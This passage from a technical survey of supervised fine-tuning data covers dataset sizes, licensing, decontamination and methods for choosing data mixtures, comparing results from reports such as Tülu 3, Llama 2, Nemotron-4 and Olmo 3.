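*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Zhongguancun Academy in China. Its SFT data has 4,921,933 examples and combines open datasets with answers the developers collected from other models (in-house distillation). The report divides the data by purpose rather than by source, with 96.5% classed as general and 3.5% used to train the model to work with tools.

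The tool data shows the in-house work most clearly. To collect examples of terminal use, the developers had Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 attempt tasks in isolated environments. A test program then checked whether each task had succeeded, regardless of what the model reported. The developers have released the data for each training stage, so the data they produced in-house is now public.

| Recipe | SFT examples | Who wrote the answers | Availability of the data |
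|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | About 13,000 | Contractors | Private |
| *Llama 2* | 27,540 | Vendors' annotators | Private |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | About 1 million | Mostly models | Pipeline released |
| Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues | 939,344 | Mostly models, many of them closed | Released |
| *Rufus-Air* | 9,014,929 | Mostly open-weight models | Already public |
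| *ZGCM-1* | 4,921,933 | Models, for the in-house part | Released |

The largest of these sets has more than 300 times as many examples as Llama 2's, and the examples are longer. An average Rufus-Air example has about 3,000 tokens that count towards the loss, since many contain long reasoning or a series of tool calls. Nobody could have paid people to write that much at 2023 prices. Meta was mainly teaching a model to hold a conversation, while Amazon's team also wanted its model to solve competition problems and repair software.

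### Is quality all you need?

In a section headed "Quality Is All You Need", *Llama 2* reports that results "notably improved" when Meta set aside third-party examples and used fewer, better ones from its own vendors. The paper cites a similar finding from LIMA, which used 1,000 examples.

Meta changed at least four things at once. The new data came from a different source, and Meta believed it was of higher quality. There was also far less of it, and its format differed because many of the public examples were not dialogues. The paper describes the improvement in words and has no ablation table for this step, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed.

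Meta would have needed a few more training runs to separate the effects of quantity, format and answer quality. It could have tuned one model on a random 27,540 of the public examples to test quantity alone, and another on public examples rewritten as dialogues, with the same content, to test format. A third test could have compared careful and careless vendor answers to the same prompts. Meta's observation about vendors comes closest to this last test, since all the vendors supplied data for the same purpose. It suggests that quality matters, but the vendors' prompts may have differed as well as their answers.

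OpenAI's comparison with FLAN also changed several variables at once, but it shows that more data is not always better, because the much smaller dataset produced the better results.

*ZGCM-1* reports a more controlled experiment. Its developers started with a pool of about 2.08 million SFT examples and filtered it in two ways. The broader filter left about 1.83 million examples, and the strictest left about 1.15 million. They then tuned the same base model on each version with the same procedure:

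| Test | What it measures | Minimal processing | Broader filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
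| Mean | | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

The developers conclude that the quality of SFT data matters more than its volume, but the table supports a weaker claim. The mean rose by about one point only because of BBH. Without BBH, it falls from 69.6 with minimal processing to 68.9 with the strictest filter. One programming score dropped by six points while the other rose by three. Filtering may also have changed the balance of tasks, because examples in the strictest version had to pass checks on style and capability as well as quality. The published comparison doesn't include a random sample of 1.15 million examples, which would have been a useful control.

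The developers discarded 45% of the pool with strikingly little loss. Filtering saves computing, and much of the removed data evidently helped little.

Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of quantity more directly by training on samples of different sizes from the finished Tülu 3 mixture, keeping the proportions of the sources the same. Average performance kept rising up to the full 939,344 prompts, with large gains in grade-school maths, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the data grew.

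Small differences in any of these experiments may be due to chance. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on their 70-billion-parameter model and changed only the random seed, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. The ZGCM-1 experiment used a different model and different tests, so these ranges do not apply to it directly, but they show that chance can produce a one-point gain in some settings.

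A small set of good examples can beat a much larger set that suits the task badly, but Meta's slogan is wrong if taken literally. Llama 2's result does not show that 27,540 examples would be enough for every skill, and the gains in Tülu 3 suggest that they would not be. The slogan probably fits chat style best and maths much less well, which is consistent with the results from LIMA and from Raghavendra and colleagues.

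### What licences and providers' terms allow

Developers also differed in which data they thought they were entitled to use. *Rufus-Air* lists the licence of each of its 17 sources. Seven use Apache 2.0 and three use MIT, both originally software licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute the material, including commercially, if they keep the required notices. Six use Creative Commons Attribution, which allows much the same as long as users give credit.

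The last dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, is restricted to research and its page prohibits commercial use, although the model that generated its answers has a more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A company that wanted to sell a model built with this recipe would have to find out whether the restriction applies to the trained model, or leave the dataset out.

A licence can only pass on rights that its issuer holds, which matters for datasets such as ShareGPT. People posted their conversations with ChatGPT on the ShareGPT website, and others collected them into datasets. Lambert and colleagues call ShareGPT's legal provenance questionable because the users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations or release them as a dataset. They used WildChat instead. They also removed the ShareGPT part of UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and decided against HelpSteer2, Nvidia's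 human-annotated preference data, because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT. Many public datasets are built from other datasets, so the researchers had to trace these connections by hand.

Ai2 considered ShareGPT conversations too doubtful to use, but Nvidia used ShareGPT prompts in its preference data. One of Rufus-Air's 17 sources, a collection of examples of reasoning with tools, also derives from ShareGPT conversations but has an Apache 2.0 licence. A reader who checked only that licence would not learn of Ai2's doubts about the original material.

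A dataset's licence is separate from the contract between a model's provider and its customer, so a dataset can have a clear licence while its creator's use of the model is still in dispute. Terms that restrict training on outputs could apply to Tülu 3's answers from GPT-4o and Claude and to ZGCM-1's terminal examples from Claude, depending on what the terms said at the time and what kind of model the customer was building.

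Nvidia avoided much of this uncertainty by starting with Mixtral as its generator, which it says it chose for its permissive licence and its strength. It released its own models under a licence that explicitly permits using and distributing their outputs, and it recommends the models for generating training data. Rufus-Air's mostly open-weight sources have a similar advantage, although someone still has to check each model's licence.

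Proprietary data needs permission too. OpenAI relied on its notice to Playground customers, and Meta on its contracts with vendors. A developer that keeps its data private can settle permissions directly with the people involved, which is an advantage over using a dataset that several parties have already handled. However, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own account of those permissions.

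### Why outsiders cannot check a private mixture

Most claims about private data are hard for readers to check. *Llama 2* prints two of its 27,540 fine-tuning examples. Ouyang and colleagues report what share of their customers' prompts went to each type of task, and give invented prompts that resemble the real ones. Readers can tell roughly what the data was like, but they can't look for errors in it, count its refusals or train another model on half of it. They also can't find out why one of Meta's vendors did better than another.

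In November 2024, when Ai2 published its recipe, Lambert and colleagues found that developers had not released the post-training data for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

Outside researchers can check public datasets for contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. Lambert and colleagues counted a training prompt as a match when the eight-token sequences it shared with a test question covered more than half of that question. They removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a public set of maths problems, because of overlap with the MATH benchmark, and 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat because of overlap with safety tests. A model trained on the original versions could have scored well partly by remembering the questions. Because the datasets were public, the researchers could also release cleaned copies.

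Amazon's team removed 4,187 examples from the *Rufus-Air* mixture after similar searches, 3,321 of them from a single synthetic dataset that overlapped with Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal. The team also made some decisions that others might dispute, such as keeping 11,874 examples that had matched a programming benchmark, on the grounds that the shared text was routine testing code. Anyone can download the data to check this decision, whereas only people at Meta can inspect the Llama 2 annotations.

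Researchers still can't check everything when the data is public. Searches for shared phrases can miss reworded test questions, and Amazon's team acknowledges that its filters cannot rule out all leakage. If a closed model wrote the answers, its own training data is also hidden. Researchers can read every answer that GPT-4o contributed to Tülu 3, but they can't find out whether GPT-4o had trained on the benchmarks later used to test Tülu.

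## How the proportions of a mixture are chosen

Developers have to decide how much of each data source to use. Seven sources allow 127 combinations even before the amounts are varied, and testing each combination takes a training run. Developers therefore rely on rules of thumb, a limited number of tests and, more recently, statistical models fitted to small runs.

### Example share and token share

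Developers usually describe a mixture by counting examples. But the loss is a sum over answer tokens, so a source with long answers has more influence than its number of examples suggests. If source i supplies a share w_i of the examples, and its answers have ℓ_i tokens on average, then

token share of source i = w_i ℓ_i / Σ_j w_j ℓ_j

The two shares differ widely in the *Rufus-Air* mixture. The average lengths below come from dividing its published token counts by its example counts.

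| Type of data | Share of examples | Average answer tokens per example | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent (using tools) | 39.6% | 1,080 | 14.2% |
| General chat | 17.7% | 2,060 | 12.2% |
| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 1,740 | 8.8% |
| Mathematics | 12.7% | 6,950 | 29.4% |
| Code | 8.8% | 5,360 | 15.7% |
| Coding agent | 6.1% | 9,690 | 19.7% |

With the overall average of about 3,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.396 × 1,080 / 3,000, or about 14%, for general-agent data and 0.127 × 6,950 / 3,000, or about 29%, for mathematics. Counted by examples, the mixture mainly teaches tool use, but mathematics supplies about twice as many training tokens as general-agent data.

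How the software adds up the loss determines whether a dataset's share of the answers or its share of the tokens matters more. Suppose a batch has one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900. If the software sums the loss over all the tokens, the longer answer supplies about 90% of it. If the software first averages within each answer, each one supplies about half. While developing Tülu 3, Ai2 found that models trained with its own software scored worse than models trained elsewhere. The researchers traced most of the gap to a widely used library that could weight tokens differently depending on how it divided up a batch. They switched to a plain sum, which counts every token equally.

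Even token share is only a rough measure of a dataset's influence on the model. Tokens that the model already predicts well hardly change its weights, so a long solution full of routine algebra may affect the model less than its length suggests.

### Combining mixtures for separate skills

Ai2 built the Tülu 3 mixture one skill at a time. Its researchers started with a Llama 3.1 model tuned on their previous mixture, Tülu 2, and looked for skills where it lagged behind the best models. For each of these skills, they collected or generated data, tuned models on that data alone and kept the mixture that scored highest on that skill, ignoring all other tests. These specialist models' scores gave a rough upper bound on what a general model could reach with the same data.

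They then combined the specialist mixtures and tuned a general model on the result. When the model was weak at a skill, they added or removed datasets, and they cut down sources large enough to dominate the mixture. OpenMathInstruct 2, for example, has almost 22 million prompts, but the final mixture contains only 50,000. After SFT on that mixture, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 60.1 on Ai2's tests, compared with 48.3 for a model tuned on the Tülu 2 mixture. Some of this gain must come from the new data rather than the proportions. The procedure also relies on the researchers' judgement at almost every step.

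### Testing one source at a time

A leave-one-out test measures what a source adds to a mixture that already contains the others. The developer trains one model on the full mixture and, for each source, another model on the mixture without it, then compares the scores.

Huber, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this test in *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* for a 1-billion-parameter model that Meta built for phones and other small devices. They had seven public datasets with 7.64 million examples in total. In the first stage of instruction tuning they sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, so FLAN and a large set of maths problems from Nvidia made up about 70% of the training data in that stage. Giving the small datasets more weight made the model worse.

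One likely reason is repetition. The chat dataset has only about 40,000 examples. With equal shares for all seven datasets, a run of 7.64 million examples would repeat each chat example about 27 times and leave most of FLAN unused.

Before the second stage, the team left out each dataset in turn. Scores fell most without the Tülu 3 data or an Nvidia set of science questions, and the team changed the second-stage proportions accordingly. The two make up only about 12% and 6% of the pool, so a dataset's size is a poor guide to its value.

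Huber and colleagues also compared equal shares with proportions from an automatic method, which uses a simulated training run to estimate how useful each source is. The automatic proportions scored clearly higher, but the report is inconsistent about the margin. Equal shares averaged 17.9%, while the automatic proportions averaged 45.2% according to the table and 32.7% according to the text.

Ai2 ran similar tests on the finished Tülu 3 mixture, removing four groups of data one at a time. Each removal lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 1.2 to 2.1 points, well above the 0.3-point variation between random seeds.

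Leave-one-out results are easy to misread. If two sources teach the same skill, removing only one may not hurt performance, even though removing both would. Removing a source also either shortens the training run or allows more training on the other sources, and the measured effect includes that change.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test in *Open Thoughts*, training on one source at a time. They compared 62 sources of questions for reasoning models, taking 31,600 questions from each, repeating some where a source had too few, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them all. They then tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each set. The model tuned on the best source of programming questions averaged 27.5% on coding tests, and the one tuned on the lowest-ranked source averaged 7.0%. When the researchers then mixed sources, taking questions from the best one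 or two worked better than spreading them over the best 8 or 16.

Huber and colleagues, by contrast, found that diverse data helped. But the two teams wanted different things from their models. Guha and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics, code and science, where adding a weaker source of maths questions mostly displaces better ones. A phone assistant also has to summarise messages, rewrite text and call functions, and no single source teaches all of that.

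### Changing the proportions during training

A fixed mixture gives each source the same share throughout training, even if the model learns most of what it can from one source early on. *DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lets the shares change during training.

They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler has to find out which slot machines pay best while playing them. Here each dataset is a machine, and the payoff is how fast the model is learning from it. Every 50 steps, the method takes a small batch from each dataset and measures the fraction by which one trial update lowers the loss on that batch. It keeps a running average of this payoff, Q_k, for each dataset k, and samples the dataset with probability

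p_k = (1 − γ) · p⁰_k exp(βQ_k) / Σ_j p⁰_j exp(βQ_j) + γ/K

Here p⁰_k is the dataset's original share and K is the number of datasets. The setting β controls how strongly the payoffs affect the proportions, and γ guarantees every dataset a minimum share.

Suppose two datasets start with shares of 80% and 20%, and the smaller one's average payoff is higher by 0.2. If β is 5, the smaller dataset's weight relative to the larger one grows by a factor of about 2.7, and its share rises to about 40%, ignoring the guaranteed minimum.

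On the Tülu 3 mixture, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 63.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.6 with the original proportions and 56.7 with equal shares for all 19 datasets. The gain over the original proportions is modest, but Shin and colleagues averaged their results over three runs that differed little.

The method seems to depend heavily on the original proportions, p⁰. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and the Tülu 2 mixture, the full method averaged 27.7. Without p⁰ in the formula, the average was 25.9, below the 26.7 that the model reached with the proportions unchanged. A falling loss is evidently a weak guide by itself. This is consistent with Rufus-Air, whose training loss kept falling long after its test scores had levelled off.

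Shin and colleagues estimate the extra computation at 12.7% (19/50 × 1/3). They assume one forward pass for each of the 19 datasets every 50 steps, with each pass taking a third of the computation of a full training step. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the method as making a separate trial update for every dataset, which would take more computation.

### Marking examples by quality

Developers can also keep all their data and mark which examples are better. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) did this with about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Keeping only the GPT-4 conversations would have left little data, while ordinary SFT on all of them would have trained the model mostly on the weaker answers.

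The researchers changed the template to label each turn as GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and gave the GPT-3.5 conversations a lower weight in the loss. If that weight were a tenth, for example, GPT-4's conversations would make up almost half of the effective mixture instead of about 9%. When people used the finished model, every prompt carried the GPT-4 label so that the model would answer as it had learned to from the better source.

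The resulting 13-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 77.3% on three chat benchmarks. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 at the same size, which also had RLHF, reached 74.4%. GPT-4 was the judge on at least two of the benchmarks and may have favoured a model that imitated it, so the researchers also used other judges as a check. The method suited a time when strong answers were scarce, but a year later Ai2 could use GPT-4o to replace answers from weaker models.

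### Training in stages

Changing the weights in a data mixture doesn't always resolve a conflict between skills. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Nvidia reports that learning several behaviours at once could prevent its model from doing well on every one. The problem was worst in programming, where none of the weightings Nvidia tried suited every task.

This is why Nvidia split SFT into two stages, training for one epoch on its 800,000 coding examples and then for three epochs on the 200,000 general ones. It kept 2% of the coding examples in the second stage to limit forgetting.

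The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 57.3 for the base model to 70.7 after the coding stage. It fell to 66.5 after the general stage, so the model kept about two thirds of its gain. During the general stage, its MMLU score rose from 72.2 to 78.3 and its GSM8K score from 77.6 to 87.9.

According to Nvidia, the two stages gave better results on every task. However, the published scores are for a single model at successive stages, with no model trained on the same data in one stage for comparison. The scores also don't show whether 2% was the right amount of code to keep.

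The order of training may matter even when the data is identical. In a small pilot, Shin and colleagues divided the Tülu 2 mixture into thirds according to how well another model predicted the answers. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 26.4 when trained on the least predictable third first and 25.9 when trained on it last, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Sources that help one task and hurt another

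Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, tested mixtures much more systematically, with 751 fine-tuning runs. They took 110 research papers on how the body controls movement and had GPT-5-mini turn passages from them into eight types of task. The three most relevant here are definitions, multi-hop questions (which require combining two pieces of evidence) and critiques of a study's methods. Because all eight types came from the same papers, the tasks differed mainly in what the model had to do.

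Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen sources, so adding a source meant using fewer examples from the others. Developers with limited computing face the same trade-off. For the main measurements, the researchers tested the model on a type of task that was not in its training mixture. The main models were the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

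For each target task T, Siboni and Rostami fitted a regression:

accuracy on T = μ_T + Σ_S β_{S→T} · z_S + error

Here z_S is 1 if source S is in the mixture and 0 otherwise, μ_T is a constant, and β_{S→T} is the estimated change in accuracy on T from adding S. The model is additive, so each source has the same effect whichever others are present. The researchers then subtracted the average β for each target, so each effect is relative to that of an average source. They call the full set of effects a transfer map.

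This is the part of the map that involves multi-hop questions, for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points:

| Other task type | Effect of its data on multi-hop accuracy | Effect of multi-hop data on its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Causal explanations | +2.6 | +10.7 |
| Filling in blanks | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Matching terms | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 0.0 | +0.3 |
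| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Critiques | −9.7 | −3.9 |

Training on definitions helps a model answer multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions makes it worse at definitions. The effect of one task on another differed measurably from the reverse effect in 14 of the 28 pairs of tasks for Qwen3-32B and in 13 for the Mistral model. In 3 of those pairs for Qwen3-32B and 4 for the Mistral model, one direction clearly helped and the other clearly hurt.

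This is a problem for developers who choose sources by their similarity to the target, because similarity is the same in both directions and doesn't show whether a source helps or harms the target. When Siboni and Rostami selected the same number of sources by similarity, scores on multi-hop questions and critiques were 3 to 10 points lower than when they used the map.

The study also casts doubt on a common reading of the evidence that training on more tasks is better. The number of sources in a mixture is the sum of all the z_S. If the regression also included a bonus for each additional source, adding 1 to every β and subtracting 1 from the bonus would leave every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot separate a benefit of variety from the benefit of the average source. A particular source may hurt even if the average one helps. On mixtures left out of the fit, which sources were present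 explained 77% of the variation in Qwen3-32B's accuracy, while the number of sources explained 11%.

The researchers kept every source whose β was positive before the average was subtracted. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, this excluded critiques and both kinds of multiple choice. The model tuned on the remaining four sources answered 34% of the multi-hop questions correctly, against 22% with an equal mixture of all seven and 20% with no tuning. In the equal mixture, one harmful source had cancelled most of the gain from the others. Accuracy on critiques similarly rose from 8% with the equal mixture to 16%.

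Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before training these models. They expected a gain of 9.9 points on multi-hop questions and got 11.9, averaged over three runs. Across eight such tests, their predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, while a prediction of no change would have been off by 6.2.

The regression may not be necessary. A simpler method trains on each source alone, as Guha and colleagues did, and keeps the sources with the highest scores. On the movement papers, it came within 3 points of the map in single-run comparisons.

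A map fitted with only 24 runs, which took about 22 hours on one high-end processor, kept 96% of the full map's gain on Qwen3-32B. The mixtures chosen with this 32-billion-parameter model also beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen models. However, over the eight tests, mixtures chosen for one task scored 2.4 points lower than the equal mixture on the other tasks, which matters to anyone building a general assistant.

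The map predicted the effects of order much less well. When a 4-billion-parameter model trained on definitions and critiques in separate blocks, its multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher if the definitions came last. The researchers had predicted that putting the more helpful source last would always be better, but this held for only one of the five pairs in their main test, and one pair clearly showed the opposite. A developer who trains in stages, as Nvidia did, probably has to test the order for each combination of skills.

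These results come from an unusual setting, a set of papers on one narrow subject, and it is unclear how far they extend. On that subject, the maps for the two main models correlated strongly with each other (0.88), but they correlated much less with a map from abstracts on cancer immunotherapy (0.28 and 0.55). The immunotherapy collection was also far smaller, so the change of subject may not explain the difference.

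GPT-5-mini wrote both the training examples and the reference answers. For open-ended tasks, a program marked an answer correct if its meaning, as measured by another model, was close enough to the reference. No person judged the answers. The score also depends partly on how many sentences the model writes, which changes with the training data. When the researchers counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains, both on multi-hop questions, remained, but two of the other effects disappeared or reversed.

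The runs also don't separate the effect of which sources are used from the effect of how many examples each supplies. With four sources instead of seven, each supplies 1,500 examples instead of about 857, so some of the gain could come from the extra examples per source.

Most importantly for SFT, the Qwen and Mistral models had already been through post-training, so the study measures the effect of adapting a finished assistant to a specialist subject. A base model learning to follow instructions for the first time, from millions of examples, might respond differently. It seems likely that a data source could still hurt performance on a task it resembles, but the sizes of the effects may differ.

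### Decontamination

Most of these methods choose a mixture by its test scores, so they can favour a source because it contains the test questions. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can solve half of them without having seen them. If its training data included 50 of the questions, 25 of which it could not otherwise solve, and it remembers the answers, it will score 55%. A leave-one-out comparison would attribute the five-point gain to the contaminated source, and the developer might then give that source a larger share.

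Decontamination means finding and removing such overlaps. For ten benchmarks, Amazon's Rufus-Air team took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and searched for them in every training conversation. They dropped any conversation that contained at least half of the phrases from any one item.

For the mathematics and graduate-level science tests, the team checked every eight-word phrase for overlap. They also used a model to find passages with similar meaning and read the closest matches. The phrase search found 26 overlapping pairs, and the team confirmed another 42 by reading, so matching words alone would have missed most of them.

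For Tülu 3, Ai2 tried searching the training data for test questions by meaning, but could not reliably tell a reworded question from a different one on the same topic. Its phrase search caught maths problems that differed only in their numbers. Ai2 counted a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. If the overlap was with a test reserved for the final evaluation, Ai2 discarded the whole dataset. If it was with a test used during development, Ai2 discarded the dataset only if the model performed about as well without it, and otherwise removed just the matching examples.

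Tülu 3's average score fell slightly over several rounds of decontamination. This can mean that the earlier score included answers the model had memorized, in which case the model is no less capable than before. But the removed examples may also have been good practice, particularly in mathematics, where a problem similar to a test question can teach a method that works on many others. The original test can't separate these explanations, but one written after the developer collected the data can help. If the score falls on the old test but not on the new one, memorized answers are the more likely cause.

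Repeated testing can inflate scores even when no questions have leaked. A developer who compares hundreds of mixtures on the same tests will tend to pick one that suits those tests, partly by luck. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on their data, so they set four benchmarks aside until they had finished. On one of these, AIME 2025, their final 7-billion-parameter model scored 53%, 15 points more than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had tuned on R1's answers. Their choices therefore also worked on problems they had not used for selection.

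## How the mixture affects skills and chat style

Most instruction datasets improve a few skills and leave the rest unchanged or slightly worse. The model also learns a style of answering from them. The data that most improves knowledge or reasoning often does little to improve chat.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model separately on each of 12 public datasets and on two mixtures. One mixture combined four datasets with human-written answers: FLAN v2, a set of worked reasoning problems (CoT), Dolly and OpenAssistant. The other added ShareGPT and two datasets with answers from OpenAI's models to those four. The tuned models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, but they share a base model and training method, so the differences between them come from the data.

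For the chat score, GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 805 requests with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the tuned model won, along with some of the other results:

| Training data | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (maths) | TyDiQA (11 languages) | HumanEval (programming) | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – |
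| FLAN v2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
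| Human and GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

FLAN produced the highest knowledge score and the lowest chat score. ShareGPT was best for chat, and the worked problems nearly tripled the base model's maths score. The mixture of human and GPT data had the highest average score, but it scored 14 points lower on chat than ShareGPT alone.

Eight of the 12 datasets lowered the multilingual score. The researchers suspect that the model forgot some of what it had learned in pretraining, because most of these datasets contain little or no text in other languages.

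Whether a person or a model wrote the answers mattered less. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's answers, and the model trained on them won far more chat comparisons than the one trained on Alpaca, whose answers came from Davinci-003. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are the most closely matched datasets, with 52,002 examples each and prompts of almost the same average length, but GPT-4's answers were about 2.5 times as long as Davinci-003's. Training on GPT-4's answers instead of Davinci-003's raised the chat score from 21.9% to 63.1%, but raised the knowledge score by only 1.9 points.

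The chat scores reflect GPT-4's preferences as the judge as well as the quality of the answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a 0.96 correlation with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, since it is good at other tasks, and longer answers often contain more information. The long answers in these datasets also tended to come from stronger models, so the correlation can't show how much of the win rate is due to length.

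A human evaluation suggests that GPT-4 missed some differences in quality when it judged the models. The researchers asked 18 experts, who were colleagues or students, to assess answers to 332 requests. The experts found more acceptable answers from a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture than from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human and GPT mixture. GPT-4 had given the smaller model a higher win rate (48.6%, compared with 43.4% for the larger model). The experts counted an answer as acceptable if it did what the request asked without significant errors or repetition.

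### Removing and adding sources in newer mixtures

When Ai2 removed groups of data from the finished Tülu 3 mixture, the average score fell only slightly because the losses were concentrated in a few tests. These are the results that Lambert and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter model after SFT:

| Test | Full mixture | Without WildChat | Without persona data | Without maths data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
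| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 70.1 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.5 | 31.8 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| Average of 12 tests | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 58.2 |

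WildChat, the collection of real conversations with GPT-4, mattered most for chat. Without it, the chat score fell by about 40%. Removing the mathematics data hurt mathematics performance but had almost no effect on other skills.

IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. Training without the persona data, which GPT-4o wrote around short descriptions of people, lowered the IFEval score by 19 points. Only about 30,000 of the persona prompts, or 3% of the whole mixture, train this skill. They cover the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test rather than a general ability to follow instructions.

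Lambert and colleagues also list GSM8K among the scores that dropped without persona data, but in their table it rose slightly. Overlap between sources probably explains this. About 114,000 maths prompts from other datasets stayed in the mixture, and they were evidently enough for grade-school problems.

These effects are modest compared with that of the base model. All the mathematics data together accounted for 8 points on MATH, while training Qwen 2.5 7B instead of Llama 3.1 8B on the same full mixture raised the score by 18 points. On an earlier mixture, the average score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0 depending on the chat template, a gap about as large as the effect of removing WildChat.

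Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, added sources instead of removing them. To choose the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without writing out its reasoning first, they began with 100,000 mixed examples. They then added data of one type at a time and tuned an older OLMo 2 model on each combination:

| Data added | MMLU | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K | MATH | Programming | Chat | IFEval |
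|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| WildChat | 51.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| FLAN | 51.9 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 6.6 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 60.3 |
| Exact instructions | 51.4 | 24.7 | 42.2 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| Mathematics | 49.9 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| Code | 51.1 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
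| Science | 53.4 | 25.3 | 34.9 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 6.8 | 57.3 |

Two findings from 2023 are well supported here. Training on FLAN improved knowledge and reasoning but not chat, and training on real conversations more than tripled the chat score and changed little else.

The side effects are less predictable. Data for following exact instructions improved grade-school maths more than the mathematics data did, but the programming score fell by more than a third. The original 100,000 examples were still in the training data, so removing examples can't explain the fall. Chance might explain some of it, because the programming test has only 164 problems. The experiment also used a weaker model and far less data than the final Olmo 3 Instruct, whose SFT mixture has about 2.15 million prompts, so the effects may differ in size there.

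### Comparisons of public and proprietary data

All the datasets in these three experiments are public, although closed models wrote many of the answers. The experiments show what a kind of task or a style of answer contributes, but not what a developer would gain by paying for proprietary data of its own.

OpenAI and Meta both compared their private data with public data and preferred their own, though Meta gave no scores. The 2023 results suggest that FLAN, one of the public datasets OpenAI used, was a weak baseline, although OpenAI had few alternatives at the time. FLAN had the lowest chat score of the 12 public datasets tested in 2023. OpenAssistant, which like OpenAI's data consists of full answers that people wrote to realistic requests, scored 18 times as high. The two studies used different base models, prompts and judges, so it is unknown how OpenAssistant would have done against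 OpenAI's data, but the scores suggest that it would have been a stronger baseline than FLAN.

The distinction between public and proprietary data can also blur when a developer trains on another model's answers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a model may reproduce parts of its training data. If it does, a developer who trains on its outputs unknowingly receives some of that proprietary data, and the company that paid for the data loses part of its advantage.

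### Answer length and formatting

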